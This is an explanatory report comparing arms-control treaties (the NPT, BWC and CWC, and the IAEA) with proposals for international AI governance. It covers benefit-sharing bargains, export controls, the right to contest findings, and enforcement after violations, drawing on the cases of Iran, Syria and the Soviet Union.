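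The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes everyone but has much less to decide. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to discuss non-military AI, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussions and consult governments on possible common understandings. The co-chairs cannot impose rules, so an objector can block little beyond the wording of a document.

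The General Assembly can decide AI matters by vote. In February 2026, it appointed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, over the opposition of the United States and Paraguay. The vote did not oblige any American company to show the panel its models.

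## Peaceful uses and the sharing of benefits

An agreement cannot bind a country that refuses to join, so arms-control negotiators attracted countries without weapons programmes partly by promising them help with peaceful uses of the same technology. AI nonproliferation proposals are meant to stop dangerous models, or the chips needed to build them, from spreading. Critics often say these proposals include the treaties' restrictions but leave out the promised help. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue in AI Frontiers that the nuclear analogy puts too much emphasis on weapons and too little on AI's potential to make countries richer.

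### What the treaties promised

Article IV of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which members must exercise in line with their promise not to acquire weapons. Members also commit to taking part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help others must do so, especially developing countries. Governments still argue over whether the right includes enriching uranium, because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

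The Soviet Union's allies proposed similar language for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1971, according to *BWC Article X* (2025). Article X repeats much of the NPT's wording on exchange. It also requires members to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development when they carry out the treaty. The article was not a main concern of the negotiators, but it gave countries that had never considered making biological weapons an extra reason to join.

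Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) makes comparable promises about chemistry and bars members from keeping trade restrictions on one another that conflict with their treaty obligations. The CWC also gives countries a reason to join, because since 2000 it has generally barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals, such as the ink solvent thiodiglycol, with countries that have not joined.

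### What members received

The promise to share peaceful nuclear technology is the best funded. The IAEA runs a technical cooperation programme in about 150 countries and territories, and in recent years has asked members for a little over €90 million a year for the programme's main fund. Split equally, that would be about €600,000 per country, although some governments pay for extra projects. The agency budgets more than €150 million a year for verification. This funding is also more secure, because members must pay for verification through their regular dues, while contributions to the cooperation fund are voluntary. Developing countries have long objected to this difference.

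Much of the IAEA's help is for things other than power stations, such as medicine and farming. Its account in *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit in Évian, describes cancer centres, CT scanners, mammography machines and crops that can withstand heat and drought. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risks at the non-profit Longview Philanthropy, thinks this help is the main reason most countries like the agency. "They're in it for the carrots," he said in CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*

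The OPCW also has a cooperation programme that trains chemists and supports laboratories in poorer countries. In 2023 the OPCW opened a centre for research and training near The Hague.

The BWC has no comparable organisation and no money of its own for such work. Since its 2011 review conference it has had a database in which members can request or offer help. *BWC Article X* reported that the database held 76 requests and 30 offers. None of the people interviewed for the paper could name a partnership that had come from it, and several who had worked for donor governments did not know of any reply to their offers. Members can also report on the help they give, but only 12 countries, the European Union and one international partnership had ever done so.

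The team interviewed 48 people from 26 countries between June 2024 and January 2025. It had invited 170 people and offices, and 13 national delegations declined, so the interviews do not represent the whole membership. They still show why the database works so badly. Poorer countries mostly ask for equipment, technology and stronger health systems, while donors mostly offer help with preventing weapons or writing national laws. Some countries do not want to advertise their weaknesses, and others do not know exactly what to ask for. Many go instead to the treaty's small support unit, which looks for a suitable donor. This has reportedly produced successful partnerships that do not appear in the database.

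Members help each other more than the BWC's own records show, because governments also train scientists and improve laboratories through bilateral programmes and health organisations. Members disagree about what Article X requires, and so about whether this help satisfies it. Several delegations, particularly from developing countries, see access to biology as what they get in return for giving up biological weapons, under a "grand bargain". Other interviewees, many from wealthy countries, regard the BWC as a security treaty and think Article X should mainly support that purpose.

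The treaty sets no level of help between everything requested and any amount at all. Donors could not meet a standard based on need, because a single unanswered request would put them all in breach. But if any amount is enough, a donor can comply by giving whatever it likes.

Cooperation can also attract suspicion. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-supported public health laboratories in Ukraine were violating the BWC. The United States and Ukraine replied that the work was legitimate and that they had documented it publicly for years. Several other governments called the work a good example of Article X in practice and warned that such accusations could discourage future partnerships.

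### Why export controls remain a grievance

The countries that promised to share nuclear technology also restrict its sale. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates what its members sell and on what terms. India had refused to join the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, but in 2008 the group exempted it from the usual requirement that buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status place all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons could reasonably complain that India had gained access to nuclear trade while keeping its weapons.

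The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological goods. In 1992 its members said they would review their controls with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied with the CWC, but the group still has controls. At BWC meetings, Cuba, Iran and Venezuela often argue that export controls and American sanctions keep them from buying medical and scientific supplies.

Most people interviewed for *BWC Article X* supported export controls, including some from the Non-Aligned Movement. Several thought controls could increase trade, because sellers are more willing to ship sensitive equipment to countries with good safeguards. Donor governments say they refuse few applications, but figures on refusals leave out sales for which companies never apply because they fear the paperwork or do not want to offend the US government. Lost sales that are a small share of a rich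 country's exports might also be a large share of what one laboratory needs.

The complaint about secrecy is better founded. The Australia Group does not explain refusals to outsiders, so a buyer may not learn what to fix and has no good way to challenge the decision. Some countries therefore wanted the failed BWC protocol to include a panel that could overrule refusals, and they still ask for one. Opponents say such a panel would let outsiders decide what a government must sell. The study suggests using the BWC's existing consultation procedure or examining the common obstacles, which would let buyers be heard while leaving the decision to the seller.

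### AI proposals that mainly restrict

American policy on AI chips fits the criticism fairly well. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and promised nothing in exchange. In its last days in office, the Biden administration announced a wider "diffusion rule" covering both chips and the weights of advanced models, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The rule divided the world into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained cut off, and most of the world faced limits somewhere in between. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

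A Carnegie Endowment article (2024) calls the most restrictive approach a "strategy of control", which would keep cutting-edge AI within a small group of American allies. A country outside that group would have fewer rights than a non-nuclear member of the NPT, since it would face the restrictions without any promise of access.

Many published proposals offer outsiders a little more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would keep the best chips from countries where frontier AI might be less safe and encourage countries to join an international AI agency. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) want an international body to certify countries whose AI rules meet minimum standards. Other countries could then refuse to sell specialised hardware to those without a certificate. The reward is permission to keep trading, which resembles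 the CWC's rule on thiodiglycol more than its promise of cooperation.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances in AI but preserve access to today's safe applications, so its reward is also something countries already have. CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States enforce chip controls more strictly while helping other countries obtain useful AI applications, partly to reduce their desire for frontier computing power of their own. This offer would be American policy, so a later administration could withdraw it.

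The criticism is wrong about the field as a whole. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposed AI bodies, treats the distribution of benefits or access as one of seven basic models. Wasil and colleagues include incentives for joining among their lessons from security treaties. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposes a negotiated "roadmap" that would tie managing AI risks to fair access. Sam Altman's July 2026 proposal also included an offer of access.

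### Four AI proposals with a bargain

Four proposals follow the nuclear bargain more closely. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe modelled a plan on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which led to the IAEA. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) proposes "NPT+". Speaking to CyberScoop, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security described a system of conditional access. Harry Law and Lewis Ho asked whether an agency with the IAEA's dual mandate to promote and control a technology could be useful for AI.

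| Proposal | What countries would get | Who would get it | If a recipient cheats | If a provider breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Cheaper access to models, computing capacity, training or cash | Members, especially poorer ones | Expulsion, and loss of chips and software | Expulsion in theory |
| NPT+ | Economic compensation, perhaps with access to models | Countries that agree not to build the most advanced AI | Pressure from the leading powers | Damage to its reputation |
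| Conditional access | Easier use of very capable models for peaceful work | Countries that accept controls on chips and training | The provider cuts off access | No remedy described |
| Dual-mandate agency, if it copied the IAEA | Technical help | Member states | The agency suspends help | Little remedy if the help depends on voluntary funds |

O'Keefe makes the most detailed proposal, in which members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep high-risk AI from non-members. The sharing is partly meant to compensate members for the burden of the other two commitments. The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and recipients would help design the programme from the start. O'Keefe acknowledges that many people in the Global South feel the IAEA's programmes delivered less than promised.

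Expulsion from Chips for Peace would hurt a country that buys its chips from the other members, but it would be a much weaker threat against the United States, whose companies and allies dominate the supply. If Congress stopped paying for the programme, poorer members could hardly punish the United States by cutting it off from its own technology. O'Keefe suggests that allies may want procedures to restrain the strongest members, but does not say what they would be. A study of arms-control agreements from Uppsala University concludes that they usually depend most on whether anyone at home is willing to pay to keep them. This would apply especially to an agreement that requires members to send money abroad every year.

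NPT+ has three parts: limits on who may develop the most advanced AI, rules or norms for those who do, and compensation for everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that excluded countries could use powerful models through an application programming interface (API), which sends a user's request to a model on someone else's computers. They think non-proliferation is easier to arrange than limits on the great powers because it protects those powers' lead. This also makes it unequal, and they acknowledge that it could divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots". They say access to the benefits would reduce this division but not remove it.

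Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect such a regime to erode. Excluded countries will protest if the compensation is too small, and companies in the leading countries will want to sell to them anyway. Leading governments may stop compensating them, or overlook violations by their friends. A formal treaty makes a promise politically harder to break, but Emery-Xu and colleagues do not say how large the compensation should be or who would decide whether a country had received it. BWC members have argued over the same omission in Article X for decades.

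In Scharre's scheme, governments would control where advanced chips go, license the data centres that train models, and monitor who trains very capable ones. Countries that accepted this would find it easier to use such models for science, but not for biological weapons. While a model stays on the provider's computers, the provider can enforce the controls against recipients by watching how they use it and refusing service, but Scharre notes that a single person could leak the model.

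In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works and counts Law and Ho among the scholars who see limits to the IAEA as a model. They point out that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear material and doubt that any one institution should be copied directly. The IAEA's dual mandate can support enforcement, since its Board can suspend help to a member that breaks the rules. In 2007 the agency suspended or cut back 22 of its 55 aid projects in Iran, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. A dual mandate can also create a conflict of interest. In 1974 the US Congress decided to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the same officials were promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety.

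### The power to contest a finding

A country that accepts controls in return for benefits needs a way to object if an inspector wrongly accuses it or a supplier wrongly refuses it. In 2026 a team at a hackathon on AI safety in the Global South examined how often arms-control agreements provide one. Team member Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi coded 128 agreements from a database at Uppsala University for access (the authority to inspect), burden (the weight of reporting and other duties), and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding).

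Agreements with stronger inspections usually imposed heavier duties on their members without giving them a matching right to reply. Agreements between two countries tended to combine strong inspections with heavy duties, while those with many members gave more room for consultation but less power to inspect. The team concluded that an "IAEA for AI" might give most countries a seat and a complaints procedure while the few with the most computing power kept real authority.

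The coding shows whether a treaty contains a procedure, but not whom it affects or whether it works. It makes the NPT look fairly mild because it doesn't record that only members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards. The pattern also doesn't show that stronger inspection causes weaker recourse. Treaties between rivals may have few formal appeals because each side can retaliate, and START's members could raise disputes in a joint commission. An appeal matters much more to a small country facing a large one.

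A separate analysis from Uppsala University supports the idea that equality between members affects verification. It scored agreements on how thorough their checks were and gave the highest scores to START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). It attributes these scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had the same reasons and ability to demand strict checks. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which came next with 48.82, fits that explanation poorly because only Iran had to open its nuclear sites. Strong checks can therefore also come from pressure on one side, and the inspected country most needs a right to reply in these unequal cases.

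The four AI bargains offer benefits, but none describes an independent appeal for a country that loses its chips or its access to a model. The need for such an appeal is the clearest lesson missing from them. Without one, a recipient would have to trust the provider to decide fairly when to withdraw the benefits.

### Does sharing spread the danger?

India's use of a Canadian research reactor for its 1974 nuclear test is the obvious example of the risk in sharing nuclear technology. O'Keefe sees a similar risk in AI, where a country might accept computing equipment and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them.

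Providers can reduce this risk by sharing the use of a model instead of the model itself. A government that leaves an agreement keeps a reactor already on its soil, but it loses access to a hosted model as soon as the provider closes its account. Users can still misuse a hosted model by bypassing its safeguards, and thieves can steal its weights, but the provider has a chance to notice and respond.

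The same feature makes hosted access less attractive to the recipient. Poorer members of the BWC ask for equipment and technology partly because they want to depend less on rich countries. A hosted model would leave them just as dependent, and could let a foreign company see their scientists' questions. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the value of non-proliferation depends on whether countries can enjoy AI's benefits without receiving the dangerous technology or its inputs. They think restrictions on chips would be difficult or impossible to maintain if ordinary industries need the same ones as advanced AI.

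### Does the market make a bargain unnecessary?

Robichaud told CyberScoop that it was unclear whether AI had a "market failure" for an international agency to correct. Countries value the IAEA's help because nuclear power requires large investments and specialised knowledge. Anyone with an internet connection can already use many AI models, and companies want more customers. A government might ask why it should accept inspections in return for something it can buy. That exchange is even less attractive because anyone can download some Chinese models. O'Keefe also expects China to offer technological aid with fewer conditions.

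But countries have no right to commercial access. Uppsala University notes that Meta withheld a model from the European Union, one of the richest markets in the world. A poorer country has less influence over such decisions, and the diffusion rule showed how quickly a foreign government could limit what companies may sell. Commercial access also does little for a hospital or university that cannot afford the service or lacks the electricity and trained staff to use it. A treaty could pay for these things even if the models were cheap.

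Nuclear fuel supply combines a commercial market with an international guarantee. Most countries buy reactor fuel from companies, but the IAEA also owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A member that keeps its safeguards obligations can buy from the reserve if its normal supply fails for reasons beyond its control, such as a political dispute. An AI agreement could similarly set aside computing capacity, spread across several countries, for members that lost commercial access despite following the rules. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes dedicated capacity for running models. A reserve of this capacity would be more useful as insurance if the company or government that had cut off a member did not also control it.

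## What happens after a violation is found

Withdrawing benefits can punish a country that breaks an agreement, but the threat works only if the country expects others to carry it out. In January 1961, when governments were arguing over how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article called "After Detection—What?" He warned that even a good chance of detection would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

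*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out Iklé's answers, which were mostly gloomy. Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to restrain cautious governments more than adventurous ones. He thought world opinion would have little effect because people forget quickly. The injured country might also hold back to avoid upsetting more important plans. Iklé divided military responses into "restorative" and punitive measures. Restorative measures, such as resuming its own tests, return the injured country to where it would have been without the treaty. Punitive measures, such as a large increase in defence spending, leave the violator worse off than before, but they are also expensive for the country that takes them.

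Restorative measures deter so little because a government that is caught loses only what it gained by cheating. Suppose a secret violation is worth 10 units to a government, and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it and wiping out the gain. The expected gain is still 1 unit, so the government should cheat if it has nothing else to lose. A penalty that always followed detection would need to be only a little over 1.1 units to deter it. If the government thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will impose the penalty after detection, the penalty must be more than 11 units.

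### Iran

An Iranian opposition group revealed in August 2002 that Iran had built nuclear facilities near Natanz and Arak. IAEA inspectors investigated while European governments negotiated, and in November 2004 Iran avoided referral to the UN Security Council by promising to suspend enrichment. It resumed related work in August 2005. The next month, the IAEA's Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* (2023) dates Iran's eventual referral to February 2006 and the first UN sanctions to that December, more than four years after the revelation. Two days after the referral, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors wider access. By the time of the sanctions, it had also enriched uranium for the first time.

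The sanctions did not stop enrichment, but *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) credits them with bringing about the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Iran then had less reason to comply, because compliance no longer protected it from sanctions, and it gradually stopped.

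The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal made sure that Russia or China could not veto the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained that Iran was in serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reports that only four of the Council's 15 members supported a six-month delay. The sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

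By then Iran's nuclear sites had become targets in a war. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. This material contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. By November 2026 the agency had been unable to verify the stockpile for about 17 months, although its target for detecting a diversion is one month.

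The inspectors had also planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) says the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were again at Bushehr, which is undamaged.

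The Board referred Iran to the Security Council again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely. The Council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any sanctions. Both countries had voted for sanctions on Iran in December 2006.

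Iran blames its alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks help explain why inspectors have since lost access, but they cannot explain the Board's finding of June 2025, which came the day before the first attack. Iran's president has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, so Iran is now bargaining over inspections that the NPT already requires it to accept.

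### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and inspectors supervised the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The threat of force worked quickly, at least for the weapons Syria declared.

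Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons. A joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the government for several attacks, including one with sarin in April 2017, but Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that November. In 2018, CWC members gave the OPCW the power to assign blame, and in April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. Syria then missed a deadline to declare its remaining weapons. In April 2021, four years after those attacks, the members suspended Syria's right to vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation.

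The suspension embarrassed the Syrian government but did little to limit what it could do at home. Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of a stronger response on the OPCW's limited powers and on Russia's vetoes in the Security Council. The United States had acted much faster by itself, firing missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the April 2017 sarin attack. It struck again with Britain and France within a week of a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. Both strikes came before the OPCW had identified a culprit, and it did not formally blame Syria for Douma until January 2023. The first strike also did not prevent the attack on Douma a year later. Syria's cooperation with inspectors improved only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

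Acting against Russia itself is harder still. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and imposed sanctions. Wasil and colleagues report that the OPCW did not open an official investigation because it considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated". Russia had already lost its seat on the Executive Council in a November 2023 election.

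### The Soviet Union

The Soviet programme was larger and stayed secret for longer. Biopreparat developed biological weapons from 1973 until 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. It produced huge quantities of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. One of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) came into force. Ken Alibek defected to the United States in 1992.

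An earlier warning came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The BWC had no inspectors who could check that claim, and the Soviet Union could veto action on any complaint to the Security Council.

After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States mostly pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private. They were negotiating the end of the Cold War with him and did not want to weaken him. This is close to what Iklé had predicted of an injured country with more important plans. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's facilities. The visits stopped within a few years without giving outsiders access to Russia's main military laboratories.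 Nobody imposed a serious penalty, and the change of government in Moscow did more to end the programme than the treaty did.

### The inspection nobody requests

The CWC at least gives members a way to check a suspicion, but no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

A request for an inspection amounts to a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, and the Executive Council can consider whether the accuser abused the procedure and should pay for the inspection. A government may also have to reveal intelligence to explain why it wants a particular building searched. Roberts notes that America's allies had often doubted its evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to convince many of them that Soviet-backed forces were using a toxic "Yellow Rain" in Southeast Asia.

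The inspection might also come too late. The treaty requires at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, which can then wait up to 108 hours before letting inspectors inside the site, a total of five days. They can watch the exits in the meantime, but someone inside could still clean equipment or destroy documents. Members therefore prefer less confrontational methods, such as asking for clarification or sending a fact-finding mission, as the OPCW did in Syria.

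Challenge inspections may have deterred some violations even though no government has ever requested one. The threat of an inspection has probably become less credible, however, because the first government to request one would now be breaking with almost thirty years of practice.

### How many agreements have any oversight

Many agreements do not provide for inspections at all. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight:

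| Level | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body has access and can confirm what states say |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves, and nobody checks |
| Consultation | States can raise concerns, with no binding procedure |
| None | No oversight |

The bottom level was the largest, with about 50 agreements, or nearly 40 per cent of the total. The data came from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. The team did the analysis there in April 2026, at a two-day event for about 60 professionals, researchers and students.

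The figure is a useful rough count, but it gives a minor nineteenth-century pact the same weight as the NPT. One of the survey's headings also applies the 40 per cent to weapons, although the team counted agreements. More important for Iklé's question, the four levels describe how states check compliance and don't cover what happens to a violator. The CWC has some of the strongest inspection powers of any treaty, yet Syria kept using chemical weapons for years after joining it.

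### What AI proposals threaten

Proposals for AI agreements contain several possible penalties, which differ greatly in speed and in who would impose them:

| Response | Who decides | How fast | If the violator is a great power or has one as its patron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chips | Governments that control chipmaking, above all the United States | New sales can stop in days, but old chips keep working | It hardly threatens the United States, and a patron can supply its ally |
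| Economic sanctions | Individual governments, a club or the Security Council | Days to announce, often years to change a policy | They are expensive to impose, and a patron can keep trading |
| Security Council referral | The agency's board, then the Council | Months or years | A permanent member can veto action |
| Sabotage | Any rival able to carry it out | Potentially hours, if the rival has prepared | The target may retaliate |

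A chip cut-off would be too slow to stop a country that already had enough hardware. With 100,000 chips like those in the earlier example, the violator could finish a dozen training runs of 10^26 FLOP in the year after its last delivery. The threat of a cut-off would be stronger against a country that rented its computing power abroad, since the provider could close the account at once.

Sanctions would also need support from governments that might not feel threatened. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. A dangerous AI system could in principle harm everyone, but a government that doubts this will not want to lose trade over another country's training run.

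Referring violations to the Security Council would repeat the IAEA's main weakness, because the United States and China can both veto action. They could agree in advance to a snapback of sanctions that no veto could block, but the one that the permanent members accepted in 2015 applied to Iran, which has no veto. They would be much less likely to accept one against themselves. The physicist Zia Mian has suggested letting the International Court of Justice settle disputes over compliance with arms-control agreements instead. In an exchange published by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), critics questioned whether a court could act quickly or effectively enough.

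"Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM) requires no agency or vote. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, described it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin by hacking the training run and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM already describes the position of the great powers, and recommends that governments make it more stable by clarifying the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

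MAIM addresses Iklé's question by making the response the centre of the plan, and it is meant to work against great powers. But a nuclear-armed state could still use each of Iklé's three escape routes. It could discourage an attack by threatening to retaliate, or circumvent one by hiding its data centres or spreading the work among many. It might also absorb the damage and resume training from a saved copy. Mutual assured destruction also had a clearer trigger, since a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a government would have to judge from intelligence whether a rival's training run had become intolerable, and a mistake could start a war.

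Iran gives some idea of what sabotage can achieve. In 2010, security experts identified the Stuxnet computer virus as an attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, probably Natanz. In June 2011, Iran announced that it would triple its production of uranium enriched to 20 per cent. The bombing in 2025 did far more damage to the enrichment plants than Stuxnet did, but left the world uncertain about the uranium they had already produced. A trained model would be even harder to account for because it is so easy to copy.

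This also changes the earlier calculation, in which detection wiped out the violator's gain. If the violator keeps a model worth 10 units even after detection, the penalty must exceed 10 units to deter the violation, however good the inspectors are. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will impose the penalty, it must exceed 100. Penalties for AI violations therefore need to be more certain than those for nuclear violations, or to take effect before training ends.

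Wasil concludes that an AI agency could provide valuable information, as IAEA inspectors did in Iran in the 2000s, even if it could not punish anyone. He expects enforcement to depend on the major powers and to be hardest when they are in conflict. He also expects compliance to rise and fall over the years, so he thinks an agreement should aim to gain time for safety research rather than prevent advanced AI forever. He imagines a joint international laboratory having perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years for this work.

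The first two conclusions fit the Iranian and Syrian cases well. The third makes sense politically but probably understates how much damage a lapse could do. Iran could return to compliance under the 2015 deal by shipping enriched uranium abroad and dismantling centrifuges while inspectors watched. A country that had trained a forbidden model could delete it in front of inspectors, but they could not reliably confirm that it had kept no copy. One serious lapse might use up most of the time the agreement had gained.

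Wasil and colleagues leave open which penalties an AI agency should be able to impose on its own. The OPCW could suspend Syria's voting rights without the Security Council, but Syria could manage without a vote. An agency that issued the certificates countries needed to buy chips, or ran a shared reserve of computing power, could take away something more valuable. That would give it considerable influence over most countries, though much less over the United States or China.

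## Did AI governance scholarship ignore arms-control history?

Many AI proposals resemble treaty mechanisms, but we can't tell from the resemblance alone whether the people who wrote them had studied the treaties. Some AI researchers clearly had. In 2015, Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published a study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, eight years before OpenAI's founders called for "something like an IAEA". Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built an atomic bomb. Grace concluded that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best.

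### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Grace's study is among the 43 works in Hatz's review, which gives the fullest picture of how AI scholars have used the nuclear record. Hatz, who works at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Center for Nuclear Disarmament, searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works on AI that used terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation". Hatz scanned their titles, abstracts and introductions, and found more works through the reference lists of those selected. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance, draw explicitly on the nuclear field, and make recommendations. Hatz sorted the 43 by the problem they addressed:

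| Problem | Nuclear history that scholars used | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The discovery of fission and the first attempts at control | Secrets leak, so developers should not leave safety research until the last moment |
| International security and strategy | Arms races, deterrence and Cold War cooperation | Closely matched competitors can be especially dangerous |
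| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA, the NPT and arms-control treaties | Inspectors may find it easier to check chips than software |
| Domestic safety regulation | Reactor safety, liability law and incident reporting | Developers should have to show that they have kept risks below an agreed level |

Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for such comparisons. Hatz replies that scholars frequently use nuclear history in ways that don't require the two to be much alike, such as borrowing concepts. For example, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race and found that investment in safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

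Toby Ord (2022) drew a warning from how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concluded that AI developers could not rely on a long secret lead in which to finish their safety research, since rivals would stay close behind even if security matched that of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. History can also make bold options respectable, because a plan for an international monopoly over dangerous AI sounds less fanciful to someone who knows that governments once discussed one over dangerous nuclear work.

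This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it makes the analogy very hard to fault, because almost any comparison can count as useful if similarities justify borrowing and differences provide warnings. A better test is whether the scholar got the history right and whether the lesson follows from it. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China does well because its lesson is specific. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, since each side risks exposing sensitive information. AI companies that want to help foreign rivals secure their models could face the same difficulty.

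Hatz's review disproves the broadest charge, that AI scholars ignored arms control altogether. It can't show what share of AI governance scholarship ignored it, because a work had to use nuclear history to be included. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, and those are the works most likely to deserve the criticism. The 43 included works vary in depth. Hatz names six as examples of detailed historical analysis, while others mainly use the nuclear precedent to frame an argument or motivate a proposal.

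The review also focuses on nuclear history alone, so a scholar who had studied only the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) would not have qualified. The review mentions the BWC once, in a list of treaties that researchers have drawn on for military AI.

### Zaidi and Dafoe on the Baruch Plan

One of the six detailed histories is *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) by the historian Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI. They studied the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

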